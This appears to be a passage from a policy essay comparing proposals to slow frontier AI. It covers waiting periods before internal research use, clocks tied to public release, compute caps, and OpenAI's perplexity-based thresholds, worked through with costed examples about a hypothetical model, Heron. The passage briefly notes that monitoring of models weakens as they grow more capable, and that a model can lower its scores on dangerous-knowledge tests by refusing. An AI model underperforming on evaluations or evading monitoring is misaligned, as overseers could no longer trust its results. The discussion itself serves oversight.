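On 30 November Amodei proposed an industry-wide rule that is narrower than annawang's, which covers almost every internal use. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes Amodei's proposal as a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for internal AI research. A company could still use Heron immediately for its accounts or customer service.

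Anthropic has started a voluntary waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving future ones, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It has also moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to work on its safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

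The six-week delay doesn't depend on a capability finding, so Anthropic couldn't have avoided it by postponing one. But outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic had already described a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. It also points out that alignment, security and safety work is exempt from the 14-day rule, and that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. A filed hash would fix the date the wait began, but someone would still have to look at the exempt work to tell whether it was safety research or capabilities research.

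Two weeks is enough for a quick test but much too short for the thorough six-week test of Heron. Sixty days would cover it with 18 days to spare.

Gould and Bostock doubt that a 60-day or 14-day wait would slow AI much. When they ran both through the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays were short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The proposal seems unlikely to provide that much time, although the estimate depends on a speculative model. It could still get tests done before use even if it hardly slowed anyone down, and companies have less reason to evade a rule that delays them only a little.

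Some people want the clock to depend on public release, which anybody can observe. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's proposal that the 60 days begin only when the public gets the model. Patel argues that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a company should take the smaller risk first. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. He calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models averaged about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's version of the Epoch index. At the rate thezvi used for Anthropic's August report, that is about three months of progress.

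A company under either rule would have trouble benefiting from a late test, because it couldn't responsibly release the model without testing it or make full use of it without releasing it. The danger is that a company that badly wants to use its new model for research would have a strong reason to declare it safe for the public too soon.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare these waits with a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into capabilities research. They think a cap is about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. For delayed findings, a different distinction in their post matters more. A lag can depend on a model's age, in which case nobody has to determine what the model can do. A freeze bars research use of any model above a fixed capability level, so a company could again gain from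 a late or weak test.

### Shared thresholds based on perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

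The company wants to place the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would score (1/64)^(−1/3), or 4. A perfect predictor would score 1.

This measure helps reduce delay because engineers can follow it throughout training and calculate it quickly, so Heron's managers couldn't plausibly claim in July that they hadn't got round to measuring it. A model also can't lower its score by refusing to answer, as it can on a test of dangerous knowledge.

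A perplexity threshold also has serious gaps. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could keep its model just short of the threshold and use those techniques to gain the rest of the capability. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time despite regarding the figures as competitively sensitive, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

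A workable version would probably need a common set of secret test passages and an outside body to run them. Even then, the number would work best as a trigger for further tests, much like the EU's compute threshold. OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do, and concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgement.

### Harmless models, rushed tests and rivals

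The main objection to strict defaults is that they burden developers of harmless models. Heron has a 70% chance of being below the threshold, but a thorough test would still cost its developer $60 million in interim obligations. Setting the interim obligation at $6 million a week would reduce that to $36 million and still remove the gain from waiting. Legislators can also exempt most companies, as annawang does with a minimum capability level and the EU does with its compute threshold. Some of the remaining spending is useful whether or not Heron can help make a weapon, since better security protects its weights from theft.

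Strict defaults also encourage quick, weak tests. With the full obligation in force until a result arrives, a one-week test that misses half of all crossings saved the developer $41.3 million. A minimum period removes most of this saving. If the obligation lasts at least six weeks however early the result comes, the expected costs over eight weeks are:

- thorough test: $60m + 0.3 × $10m × 2 = $66 million
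- quick test: $60m + 0.15 × $10m × 2 + 0.15 × $4m × 2 = $64.2 million

The quick test now saves only $1.8 million. With a 14-day minimum, it would still save $33.4 million, so the saving depends heavily on the length of the minimum. But a long minimum increases the burden on harmless models, because their developers can no longer finish early with a test that is both quick and accurate. A long minimum makes most sense for the few models at the frontier, where missing a threshold crossing could do the most damage.

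A company that follows the rules can also lose business to rivals that don't. In the two-company example, Heron's developer pays $24 million if both companies test on time and $36 million if only it does. A penalty can still deter it from delaying, which would save it only $7.2 million, but it remains $12 million worse off than if both tested on time. OpenAI similarly complains that its pause in September hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

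A national law can bind every developer in the country. Amodei wants federal rules, with states free to set stricter ones. For developers abroad, he wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. thezvi agrees that the United States has other ways to slow Chinese developers, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

Short waits also set a careful company back less than they might seem to. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. If Gould and Bostock's estimates also hold for a company that waits alone, a 60-day rule would delay it, over the whole path to superintelligence, by about as long as Anthropic held back that one model. A 14-day rule would delay it by a little over a month, which a leading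 company could probably bear while it waited for a law to cover its rivals.
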